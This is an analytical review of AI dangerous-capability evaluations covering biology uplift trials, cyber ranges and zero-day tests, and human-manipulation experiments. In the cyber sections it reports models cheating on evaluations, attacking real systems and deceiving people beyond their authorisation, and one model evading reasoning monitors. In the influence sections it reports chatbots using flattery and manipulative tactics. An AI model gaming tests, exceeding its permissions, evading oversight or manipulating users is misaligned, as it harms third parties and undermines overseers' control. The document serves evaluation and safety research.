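Hong and colleagues also pooled the evidence from all the tasks, in an analysis devised after the main results were in. They estimate that a model makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through nearly every procedure, and those who learnt to grow cells did so about six days sooner. A modest benefit therefore seems more likely than none. The result weakens the claim that the models of mid-2025 enabled ordinary beginners to make viruses, but it doesn't weaken the case for continuing to test for this ability.

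### Why results on paper and at the bench differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' computer study and the Active Site trial used much the same models, so the models' age cannot explain the gap between the results. Tacit knowledge, the obvious explanation, is probably only part of the answer.

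Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces from a supplied set, which requires analysis but no manual skill. The original study counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who reached this step as having chosen correctly, because the right pieces were among those they had asked for. But according to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them did.

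The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 41%, rather than the 21% implied by the original count. The true figure for an average beginner may be lower, since people who choose the right pieces may also be better at lab work. But many participants failed at a step where a model should have been most useful, and the models had often given them wrong advice.

The results of the cell-growing task also weaken the tacit-knowledge explanation. Specialists had expected the task to be hard to learn without a teacher, but more than half of the internet-only group managed it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to copy from a video than from a written description.

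Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it. The trial partly supports this view. Beginners picked up individual skills surprisingly well, but very few completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory and simplified procedures.

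The results also depend on how skilled participants are at using the model. On one set of molecular biology questions in the computer study, novices with models scored 25%, about half the 49% that the best model scored working alone. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could have used a photograph of a failed experiment to suggest what was wrong.

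It is less clear that more use leads to more success. In the British institute's laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, but Hong and colleagues found no such pattern for growing cells. Neither comparison randomized how much people used the model, so heavy users may have been unusually determined, or they may have been stuck. The institute also reports that novices with a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, but some novices succeed without a model, so establishing uplift requires a comparison group.

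Motivation could bias the results in either direction. Active Site paid its participants by the hour and did not let them study between sessions. A real attacker might work for months and practise every night, but would also have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid attention and get past safeguards, which the organisers had taken care of for the participants.

### How much uplift would be enough

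No company or government has an agreed figure for how much uplift is too much. Forecasts made before a trial's results are known are some help in judging those results. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the Active Site results before they came out. The respondents included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a good record of predicting events. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the model group would complete the core tasks. The virologists, who knew the work best, were the least accurate, forecasting 30% for the internet-only group and 40% for the model group.

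The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After they learnt the results, their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found success rates of 5% without models and 25% with them, their median estimate would be 0.7%. These are guesses about a rare event, but they suggest that a null result should reduce concern a little and a large positive result should raise it considerably.

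By the time a trial's results are published, the models it tested are out of date. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and the paper appeared six months after the last session. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. A new trial would therefore probably show greater uplift. But correct answers to old questions are only evidence of what a model knows, so measuring how much the newer models help people would require a new trial.

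METR (2026) published one co-author's proposals for dealing with the delay. Researchers would run large trials perhaps twice a year, alongside the quicker tests that companies run on each model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to the cost of developing a leading question set, and the harder problem was finding people able to run it. The co-author also wants companies to build safeguards before a trial proves them necessary, since good safeguards take months to develop. This advice seems right where a company can still tighten its safeguards after release. It helps little if the company has let people download the model, because nobody can take those copies back.

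Trials also need to cover more kinds of people and dangers. Nearly all of this evidence comes from novices in biology, although there were hints in OpenAI's early trial that experts may gain more. Active Site has suggested testing chemical synthesis in later trials. For now, the case for including chemical weapons in the category is based much more on question sets and expert judgment than on trials with people.

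The choice of comparison group can change the answer as well. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) described a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. The company compared Beam with the Chinese model Kimi K3 instead of with the internet alone. This is a sensible way to test whether releasing Beam would increase the risk, but it cannot show how much either model helps compared with no model. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline is closer to a measure of that. The trial was too small for a statistically significant result and involved no laboratory work, though Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

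## Testing cyber capability

Evaluators can test cyber capability directly because a model can carry out a cyberattack itself. They give the model a computer with the usual hacking tools and a target, and see whether it can break into the target. They can often get a result in hours, whereas biology evaluators need volunteers, harmless substitutes and months in a laboratory to learn whether a model's knowledge has any practical use.

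This works better than asking questions, partly because a computer can check the result, so nobody has to judge whether an answer sounds expert. In the simplest design, the tester hides a short piece of text, called a flag, where only a successful intruder could read it. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a public set of cyber tests from Fudan University, uses a similar check for some attacks on websites. The model gets the point only if its attack retrieves a random string from the site's database.

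The test is also close to the real task, because a copy of a web server has the same flaws as the original. But the test may leave out everything around the server, such as other machines, alarms and security staff. Cyber tests differ mainly in how much of this they include.

Automatic checking confirms that a model got the flag, but not how. A model that finds a shortcut may get credit for a break-in it never made, so testers still have to read transcripts. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

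### Short skill tasks

The British institute's "narrow" tasks each test a single skill, such as attacking a website, breaking weak encryption, or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. The institute grades them by how much experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the make-up of a 70-task set that the institute uses to compare models over time:

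| Level | Experience a person would need | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | A technical background but little security knowledge | 18 |
| Apprentice | About 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

In early 2024, the best models completed just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks. By late 2025 they completed 50%, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI). By then AISI had also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task. Progress then sped up, and AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model succeeded on 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks.

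Testers can run dozens of these tasks many times each, which makes the scores fairly precise. But each task isolates one skill, and a real attacker has to combine many skills without being told which one to use next.

### Measuring progress by task length

Evaluators also summarise such results as a time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. METR developed the method for software work. Testers measure or estimate how long each task takes an expert, run the model on every task, and fit a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If a model completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and very few ten-hour ones, its time horizon is one hour. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a one-hour task.

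On the institute's cyber tasks, the time horizon rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, a one-hour horizon would grow to 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, hours in a year.

In February 2026 the institute's estimate of the doubling time fell to 4.7 months. At that rate, one hour would become nearly six hours after a year and about 34 hours after two years, compared with eight hours after two years at the earlier rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that the new estimate uses a stricter standard, 80% success instead of 50%. The change of standard doesn't account for the acceleration, because the earlier estimate was eight months by either standard. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the faster trend predicted.

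Other groups have found similar rates. METR's results for software tasks imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, based on a study with ten security professionals.

The horizon of any particular model is much less certain. The institute timed people on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks would take a person eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 completed five of those six on every attempt, and the sixth as well once the institute lifted its limit on computing. The institute estimates a horizon from the fall in a model's success rate as tasks get longer, so it cannot estimate one for a model that passes nearly every task.

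That limit was 2.5 million tokens per task. A token is a short chunk of text that a model reads or writes. A task that takes a person a minute needs roughly thousands of tokens, and one that takes an hour needs millions, so a limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the suite that spring was 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation.

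The larger budget also made the trend for the past year's models about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three. A fixed budget is useful for comparing models, but to judge how dangerous a model is, evaluators should give it as much computing power as a serious attacker could afford.

### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must complete a whole chain of steps. The institute's best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

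Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 also finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes industrial equipment. The earlier version had failed on Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its failure didn't measure how well it could attack industrial equipment.

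Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes out of ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may not need a high rate. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. A full-length attempt with Opus 4.6 cost only about $85.

Liu and colleagues built eight cyber ranges with a total of 156 machines, most of them decoys. GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, completing 31.7% of the tasks on average, or 43.9% if a task counted as solved when any of three attempts succeeded. The models wasted effort on machines with no useful weakness. After taking over a machine, they often failed to search it for information that would have helped them reach the next one. The two-hour time limit may have contributed to the difficulty.

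### Unknown flaws in real software

In the most realistic tests, a model looks for flaws in software that people use, including "zero-days", which are flaws the software's makers don't yet know about. The model has clearly succeeded if its attack works on an up-to-date copy of the program. Failure is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. A successful test also uncovers a dangerous flaw, which the testers have to report to the makers and keep secret until the makers fix it.

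Liu and colleagues tested models on 110 flaws, including 18 zero-days, in 15 web applications. GPT-5.5 found and exploited 16.1% of them on average. It found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the starting page but only 11% of those six away, so it often failed because it had not explored far enough. Some models also found real flaws unknown to the researchers, including one in ComfyUI, a popular image-making program. The automatic scoring counts only the flaws on its list, so it can leave out the most important discoveries.

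### Open and closed models

A company that runs a closed model on its own computers can monitor its users and withdraw the model. It can do neither once people have downloaded an open-weight model. The institute therefore measures how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which is roughly how long defenders have before attackers can use the same ability without safeguards.

In July 2026 it estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The Chinese open model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched February's Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks but only the previous November's Opus 4.5 on the ranges. If horizons double every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can handle tasks between a third and just over half as long as the leading models can.

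AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found in December that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and made its weights public in November. It did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security. This means that a company's safeguards give defenders only a few months to fix what they can, though it doesn't mean that open models are as dangerous as the newest closed ones.

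### OpenAI's thresholds and the Astra decision

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model has High cyber capability if it removes bottlenecks that have limited the scale of cyberattacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws useful to attackers. OpenAI first treated a model as having High cyber capability in February 2026.

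A model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. "Hardened" means that the owners have closed off the easy ways in. Strong results on short tasks or weakly defended ranges cannot show that a model meets either condition.

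*Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, describes three kinds of evidence for the company's decision that Astra was Critical. The first was a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. These flaws had become public between June and August. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two zero-days during the test.

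For the third kind of evidence, specialists directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that took effect when someone opened a file. In the operating system, it found a way for an ordinary user to gain full control. This is the strongest evidence of the three because neither leaked answers nor easy targets can explain the results.

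Even so, one browser and one operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems, and OpenAI published too little for outsiders to judge how much the specialists helped. The security company Irregular also tested the model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws, but that this "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two companies may have used different targets, or meant different things by "hardened", which has no agreed definition.

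OpenAI's decision still seems right. Flaws in a widely used browser expose a very large number of systems at once, and a mistaken High rating could leave a dangerous model with weak safeguards, which is worse than the delay and inconvenience caused by a mistaken Critical rating.

OpenAI released Astra two days after the rating, at first restricting its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. In tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Because a determined attacker can try many times, OpenAI also monitors the model's reasoning and actions while it uses tools, and can stop it automatically.

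OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a problem with this second line of defence. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that included such instructions, so it is better evidence that Astra can evade monitors than that it tends to.

### When tests reached real systems

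In 2026, models under test attacked real systems outside their tests. The best-known case is the July break-in at Hugging Face, during a cyber evaluation at OpenAI. Anthropic also reported incidents, and the British institute had one.

AISI used seven models to compare two cyber ranges. It gave the models internet access, because a real attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. There were 19 such actions, including attempts to deceive people. AISI found no evidence of real harm, though in several cases only a watchful person prevented it.

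Nine of the ten runs were of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, or about one in five of that model's 43 runs. This is not a reliable estimate of how often the model would behave this way, because most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity and later runs used what earlier ones had left online. Some runs also had faulty instructions that made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. But the model sometimes broke the rules even when it had everything it needed.

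The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had made three changes and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It controls internet access more tightly and requires staff to justify it each time, it monitors tests as they run, and it has reassessed how it designs them. In August OpenAI said it had also tightened the isolation of model-written code and separated riskier work from the internet. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if its monitors raise a top-priority alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false.

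These precautions may make a test understate what a model can do, since an attacker could give the same model internet access. They are still worth taking, because a test meant to help prevent harm should not harm strangers. Evaluators can make the test somewhat more realistic by including copies of useful websites and tools.

The incidents also showed that a test of cyber capability can reveal propensity. OpenAI has since built a test that gives models nearly impossible tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. However, in different simulations, AISI found that Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain (software that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A good result in one scenario is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in another.

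### From undefended networks to defended ones

"The Last Ones" has no security staff, few defensive tools, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. When Mythos Preview first completed it, the institute concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it was inside. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders.

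Defenders matter because one failed attempt can make later ones less likely to succeed. The calculation that turned a 30% success rate into 83% depends on the model being able to fail many times and keep trying, as it can on an undefended range. On a defended network, the first failure may alert someone who closes the way in, so the later attempts are no longer independent of it.

Some of Liu and colleagues' ranges included antivirus software, traps for intruders, or an AI defender that reacted to suspicious activity. When antivirus software removed an attack program, models could often alter it and get back in. But the models repeatedly set off the traps and left warnings in the logs. Irregular's results also suggest that stealth is improving more slowly than other skills. Astra succeeded in 100% of the network attack simulations, up from 94% for Sol, but scored 52% on evading detection,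 compared with 51% for Sol.

Stronger security does not necessarily stop the newest models, though. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range so far, has better security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models succeeded in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards off, while Sol never succeeded. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

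Sol scored 94% on Irregular's network simulations, only six points below Astra, but on Zero Energy Astra always succeeded and Sol always failed. A high score on an easier range is therefore weak evidence that a model can break into a better-secured network. Evaluators who relied on the easier tests would have overestimated Sol or missed how far Astra had moved ahead of it.

Zero Energy makes it much more plausible that Astra could break into a well-run company's network if its safeguards failed. It is weaker evidence about a company whose security team is watching and can respond, because active defenders are a different obstacle from well-secured systems. The Hugging Face break-in shows that models can get into a real company's systems, but one incident cannot show how often they would succeed. To estimate that, evaluators would need ranges with defenders who respond to attacks, and would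 have to record how often the defenders notice the model before it reaches its goal.

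## How experiments on human influence are designed

To find out whether a model can change people's minds, evaluators have to let people talk to it, in an experiment known as a human-influence study. They can't use a copy of a person the way they can use a copy of a web server to test a cyberattack.

These studies can be much quicker than laboratory trials in biology, since thousands of people can take part online, but harm is harder to define. A cyberattack is bad for its victim, whereas someone persuaded by a chatbot to give up smoking may be better off. Evaluators therefore need to know both whether and how the model changed a person's mind.

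### Kinds of influence

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any influence aimed at changing what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons and leaves them free to weigh these. Manipulation bypasses their reasoning by exploiting their weaknesses or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief.

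Suppose a chatbot is promoting a sleeping tablet. Accurately describing the results of a clinical trial would be rational persuasion. Frightening the user by exaggerating the health risks of another bad night would be manipulation, and inventing the trial would be deception. The chatbot might also list this tablet first every time because the manufacturer pays for the placement. UK AISI calls this imperceptible influence, meaning influence that steers people for commercial or political ends without their noticing.

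Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and all of them have counterexamples. Nagging and peer pressure are easy to notice and need not trick anyone, so a definition that requires hidden influence or trickery leaves them out. A shocking picture of a smoker's lungs may influence people through their feelings without telling them anything new, but it isn't obviously manipulative.

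*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), an earlier paper that the DeepMind definitions draw on, acknowledges that the line between rational persuasion and manipulation is "hard to sustain in practice", because many conversations contain both. Evaluators still have to draw the line somewhere, and three borderline cases show how much the choice matters.

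### A one-sided argument, flattery and a clingy companion

A chatbot might give a user several true arguments for building a high-speed railway but deliberately leave out that such projects often go over budget. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this "rational manipulation" if the persuader leaves out the fact for fear that it would change the listener's mind, and the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. A salesperson can do the same without manipulating customers, because customers know that a salesperson's job is to sell.

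Whether the chatbot is manipulating its user therefore depends partly on what people expect of chatbots, and they may well expect balance. In the DeepMind experiments, a model secretly argued for one side of a policy question, yet participants tended to agree that it had given them a balanced and objective view. Their average rating was 3.7 out of 5 when the researchers had not told the model to manipulate them. Breakey's definition also assumes that the persuader sincerely believes the conclusion, which makes it even harder to excuse a chatbot that argues for whichever side its operator chooses.

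Flattery is harder to classify because it can exploit a user's weakness without anyone intending it to. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, interacting with a flattering model made people more convinced they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. They also trusted the flattering model more and rated its answers more highly. A definition that requires intent would exclude flattery, which seems a mistake for evaluators, since the effect on the user is the same whether or not anyone intended it.

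Flattering language does not always lead to worse decisions. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), the model was measurably sycophantic, but talking to it made people's answers more accurate on average when a question had a right answer. It also made different people's choices more alike, though less so when the researchers made the model more sycophantic. Evaluators who only counted flattering phrases would have overestimated the harm.

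Some companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, try to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies from chatbots on six platforms to users who had just said goodbye. Some replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon or would miss something. Others ignored the goodbye or implied that the chatbot would be hurt.

A guilt trip from a chatbot is a fairly clear case of manipulation, even though it is done openly. Ignoring a user's goodbye is a less clear case, because the chatbot might just be badly made. Sorting replies by tactic measures how often chatbots use each one, but researchers need a trial to learn whether a tactic makes people stay.

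### A trial from start to finish

Suppose evaluators want to know whether a model can increase support for a high-speed railway. They recruit people through a website that pays for small online jobs and ask each person to rate their support from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns them to three groups. One group discusses the railway with a model that has secret instructions to argue for it. Another reads a fixed text making the same case, and the third reads nothing about railways.

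Comparing the model group with the group that read nothing shows the total effect of talking to the model. Comparing it with the text group shows what the conversation adds beyond the effect of a leaflet. The second comparison is more informative for a company that tracks only "net new" harms, because a model that persuades no better than a leaflet adds little to what a propagandist could already do, unless it makes the work much cheaper.

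After the conversation, everyone rates their support again. Some people may change their rating to please the researchers, so a good trial also measures what they do, such as whether they sign a petition or give up part of their pay. The researchers also need to track who quits, because if people who find the model annoying leave early, the results from those who remain will make it look more persuasive than it is.

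The trial ends with a debriefing, in which the researchers explain its real purpose and correct anything false. Some researchers also contact participants weeks later to see whether the effect has lasted. These two steps conflict, because a follow-up after an immediate debriefing measures the combined effect of the conversation and the correction. Delaying the debriefing avoids this problem but leaves participants for weeks with beliefs that the researchers gave them.

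### Effect size and sample size

The usual estimate of the effect is the difference between the groups' average changes:

effect = (average change with the model) − (average change in the comparison group)

If support rises from 50 to 58 in the model group and from 50 to 53 in the comparison group, the effect is 8 − 3, or 5 points. Subtracting the comparison group's change removes any shift that would have happened anyway, for example because people had time to think.

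Effects of this size are easy to miss, because people vary so much. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about this many people in each group:

n ≈ 15.7 × σ² / d²

Here d is the effect they want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of the measurements they are comparing. The 15.7 comes from the standard error of a difference between two groups, σ√(2/n). An estimate is significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true effect has to be 0.84 standard errors larger than that threshold, or 2.80 standard errors from zero. Setting d equal to 2.80 × σ√(2/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.80², or about 15.7, times σ²/d².

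The number of people an experiment needs quadruples whenever the effect it is meant to detect is halved. On a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25, detecting a 5-point effect takes about 390 people per group, and detecting a 2-point effect takes about 2,450.

Asking for people's views before trying to persuade them can save a lot of money. Suppose ratings have a standard deviation of 25, and the ratings before and after correlate at 0.8. The changes then have a standard deviation of only about 16, so researchers who compare changes can detect a 2-point effect with about 980 people per group instead of 2,450. But people who have just stated an opinion may be reluctant to contradict it.

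Comparing two models takes far more people. If one model moves opinion by 8 points and its successor by 9, researchers would need about 9,800 people per group to detect the difference, again assuming a standard deviation of 25. The need for such large samples helps explain the size of AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, which tested 19 models on over 76,000 people. It is also a problem for a company that wants to check every new model before release, since a trial of a few hundred people could easily miss a modest increase in persuasiveness.

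### Google DeepMind's study of manipulation

Google uses trials like these to test its models for harmful manipulation, one of the dangers for which its framework sets a threshold. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine of them on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants: 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India. Each country had one trial on public policy, one on investment and one on health.

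The researchers randomly divided participants into three groups of roughly equal size. One group turned over cards on a screen with arguments or reviews favouring one option. The other two groups exchanged at least five messages with a model that had a hidden goal of promoting one option. The researchers told the model in one of these groups to use specific manipulative tactics. They gave the model in the other group only the goal, and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

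The policy trials covered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. Afterwards, participants could say they wanted to sign a petition and could donate some of their bonus (£3 in Britain) to a campaign group. In the investment trials, participants divided an imaginary £1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a real £1 bonus on their plan. In the health trials, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger but with a higher risk of side effects, and could give up part of their bonus for a few days' supply. The researchers invented the campaign groups, funds and supplements.

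The study measures efficacy (whether people changed their beliefs or behavior) separately from propensity (how often the model used manipulative tactics). The table gives some of the efficacy results as percentages. "Changed sides" covers only people who initially preferred the option that the cards or model argued against.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
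| Changed sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides on a fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides on a supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Donated to a campaign | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked their bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up money for a supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model was much better than the cards at changing people's minds about policies and funds, but it had less effect on what they did with their money. The differences in donations and spending on supplements were small enough to be due to chance. The increase in people who staked their bonus was statistically significant, but the count appears to include anyone who backed their own final plan, even if they had ignored the model's advice. The increase may be partly because discussing a plan with a chatbot makes people more confident in it.

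The model had its largest advantage in investment and its smallest in health. The cards explain some of this difference. Among people who already leaned towards the promoted option, the cards greatly strengthened that preference in 58% of cases in the health trials but only 17% in the investment trials. The health cards were presented as reviews by ordinary users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts on the investment cards. The study had no group that read nothing, so it cannot show how much the model changed people's views in total.

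To measure propensity, the researchers had a second language model search the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and maligning a group of people. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only a hidden goal. The 8.8% rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, since most users' chatbots have no hidden goal. In simulated conversations where the model was told only to help the person decide, the rate was 1.9%.

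These counts depend on the accuracy of the second model's judgments. It agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but on a harder set it matched the labels of two non-expert humans only 57% of the time. Experts who reviewed some of the hard cases agreed with the model only slightly more than chance would predict, and agreed even less with the non-experts. The difference between 8.8% and 30.3% is large enough to be believable, but the exact rates depend heavily on how the model judges borderline replies.

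In the policy trials, the model used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but changed only slightly more minds. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity and efficacy need separate tests, which seems right. The trials provide weaker evidence that manipulation adds little to ordinary argument. Only about 500 people in each group started on the opposing side, so the trials could reliably detect a gap of about 9 percentage points between the two model groups, but not one of 3. In the health trials, the instruction to manipulate clearly raised the share of people who changed sides, from 41% to 55%.

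The researchers also looked at which tactics were correlated with success. People were less likely to move towards the model's position if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned a group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. But the researchers did not assign tactics at random. The model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting, which would make the tactic look ineffective even if it helped.

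People in India differed from those in Britain and the United States on almost every measure. For example, they were more willing to act in the policy and health trials, but their existing beliefs strengthened less. The researchers take this as a reason to test models in each country where people will use them. This is sensible, but the comparison is weak evidence for it because it pools people who only saw cards with those who talked to the model. Indian participants may have been more willing to donate regardless of what they had seen. They also discussed different policies.

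### The British institute's studies

The DeepMind trials mostly concern deliberate attempts to change someone's mind, the first of three risks that UK AISI studies under human influence. This risk includes open persuasion as well as deception and manipulation. The second is a one-sided emotional bond with an AI system, which could make a person vulnerable to manipulation later. The third is imperceptible influence. The institute studies all three mainly in controlled experiments with users.

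The three risks need different designs. A persuasion study can take half an hour, which is long enough to argue about a railway. Attachments take longer to form, so a study of emotional bonds has to bring people back many times. For imperceptible influence, researchers can't rely on asking participants what affected them, because by definition they don't know, so they have to compare behaviour. They could, for instance, give half the participants a shopping assistant that favours one brand and the other half one that doesn't, then count what each group buys.

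The institute also tests deception directly with a game. A detective chats with a target and tries to work out whether the target is a man or a woman. The target is told either to be honest or to lie. People and a chatbot built to seem as human as possible take turns at both roles. The game tests how well the chatbot can lie when it is the target, and how well it can read people and draw out personal information when it is the detective. A detective who learnt nothing would still guess right about half the time, so a chatbot that kept human detectives close to 50% would be a very good liar.

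The game harms nobody, because every player knows that others may be lying. But knowing this also makes players more suspicious than they would be of an assistant they use every day, so the game probably understates how easily a model could deceive a trusting user.

Some of the institute's work on influence measures only the model's behavior, which costs less than running trials with people. In June 2026 AISI published RealityTest, which checks in five languages, in text and speech, whether AI systems say they are AI when users ask. In April it reported that the way users phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is. This complicates trials with people, because the same model may behave differently toward two groups that write differently.

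### Paid participants, low stakes and short conversations

These trials probably exaggerate a model's influence in some respects. Participants talk to the model because it is their job. In the DeepMind policy trials, they had to exchange at least five messages and could not leave the browser window, so they had no easy way to check what the model told them. Outside a trial, people can look things up, ask a friend or stop reading. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* notes that people's willingness to have long, effortful conversations about politics may limit the real effect.

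Low stakes could bias the results in either direction. Nobody has a long-held opinion about a fund researchers have just invented, so it should be easier to change people's minds about the fund than about their religion or marriage. But a £1 bonus also gives people little to hope for or fear, which leaves a manipulator less to exploit. Akbulut and colleagues found large effects on a choice between imaginary funds, which is weak evidence about what someone would do with their savings.

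Short trials are likely to miss effects that build up over time. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes five studies with 3,075 participants. In one, people repeatedly discussed personal problems with a flattering model for three weeks and reported less satisfaction with their real social lives over that time. Even three weeks is short compared with the months or years that some people spend using a companion app.

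### The ethical limit

The DeepMind trials manipulate people about something that doesn't matter because, as Akbulut and colleagues put it, causing real harm in an experiment would be indefensible. Evaluators of biological risk can similarly use a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. But this design means the trials don't directly measure what the EU's AI Act prohibits, since the Act bans certain manipulative techniques only if they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

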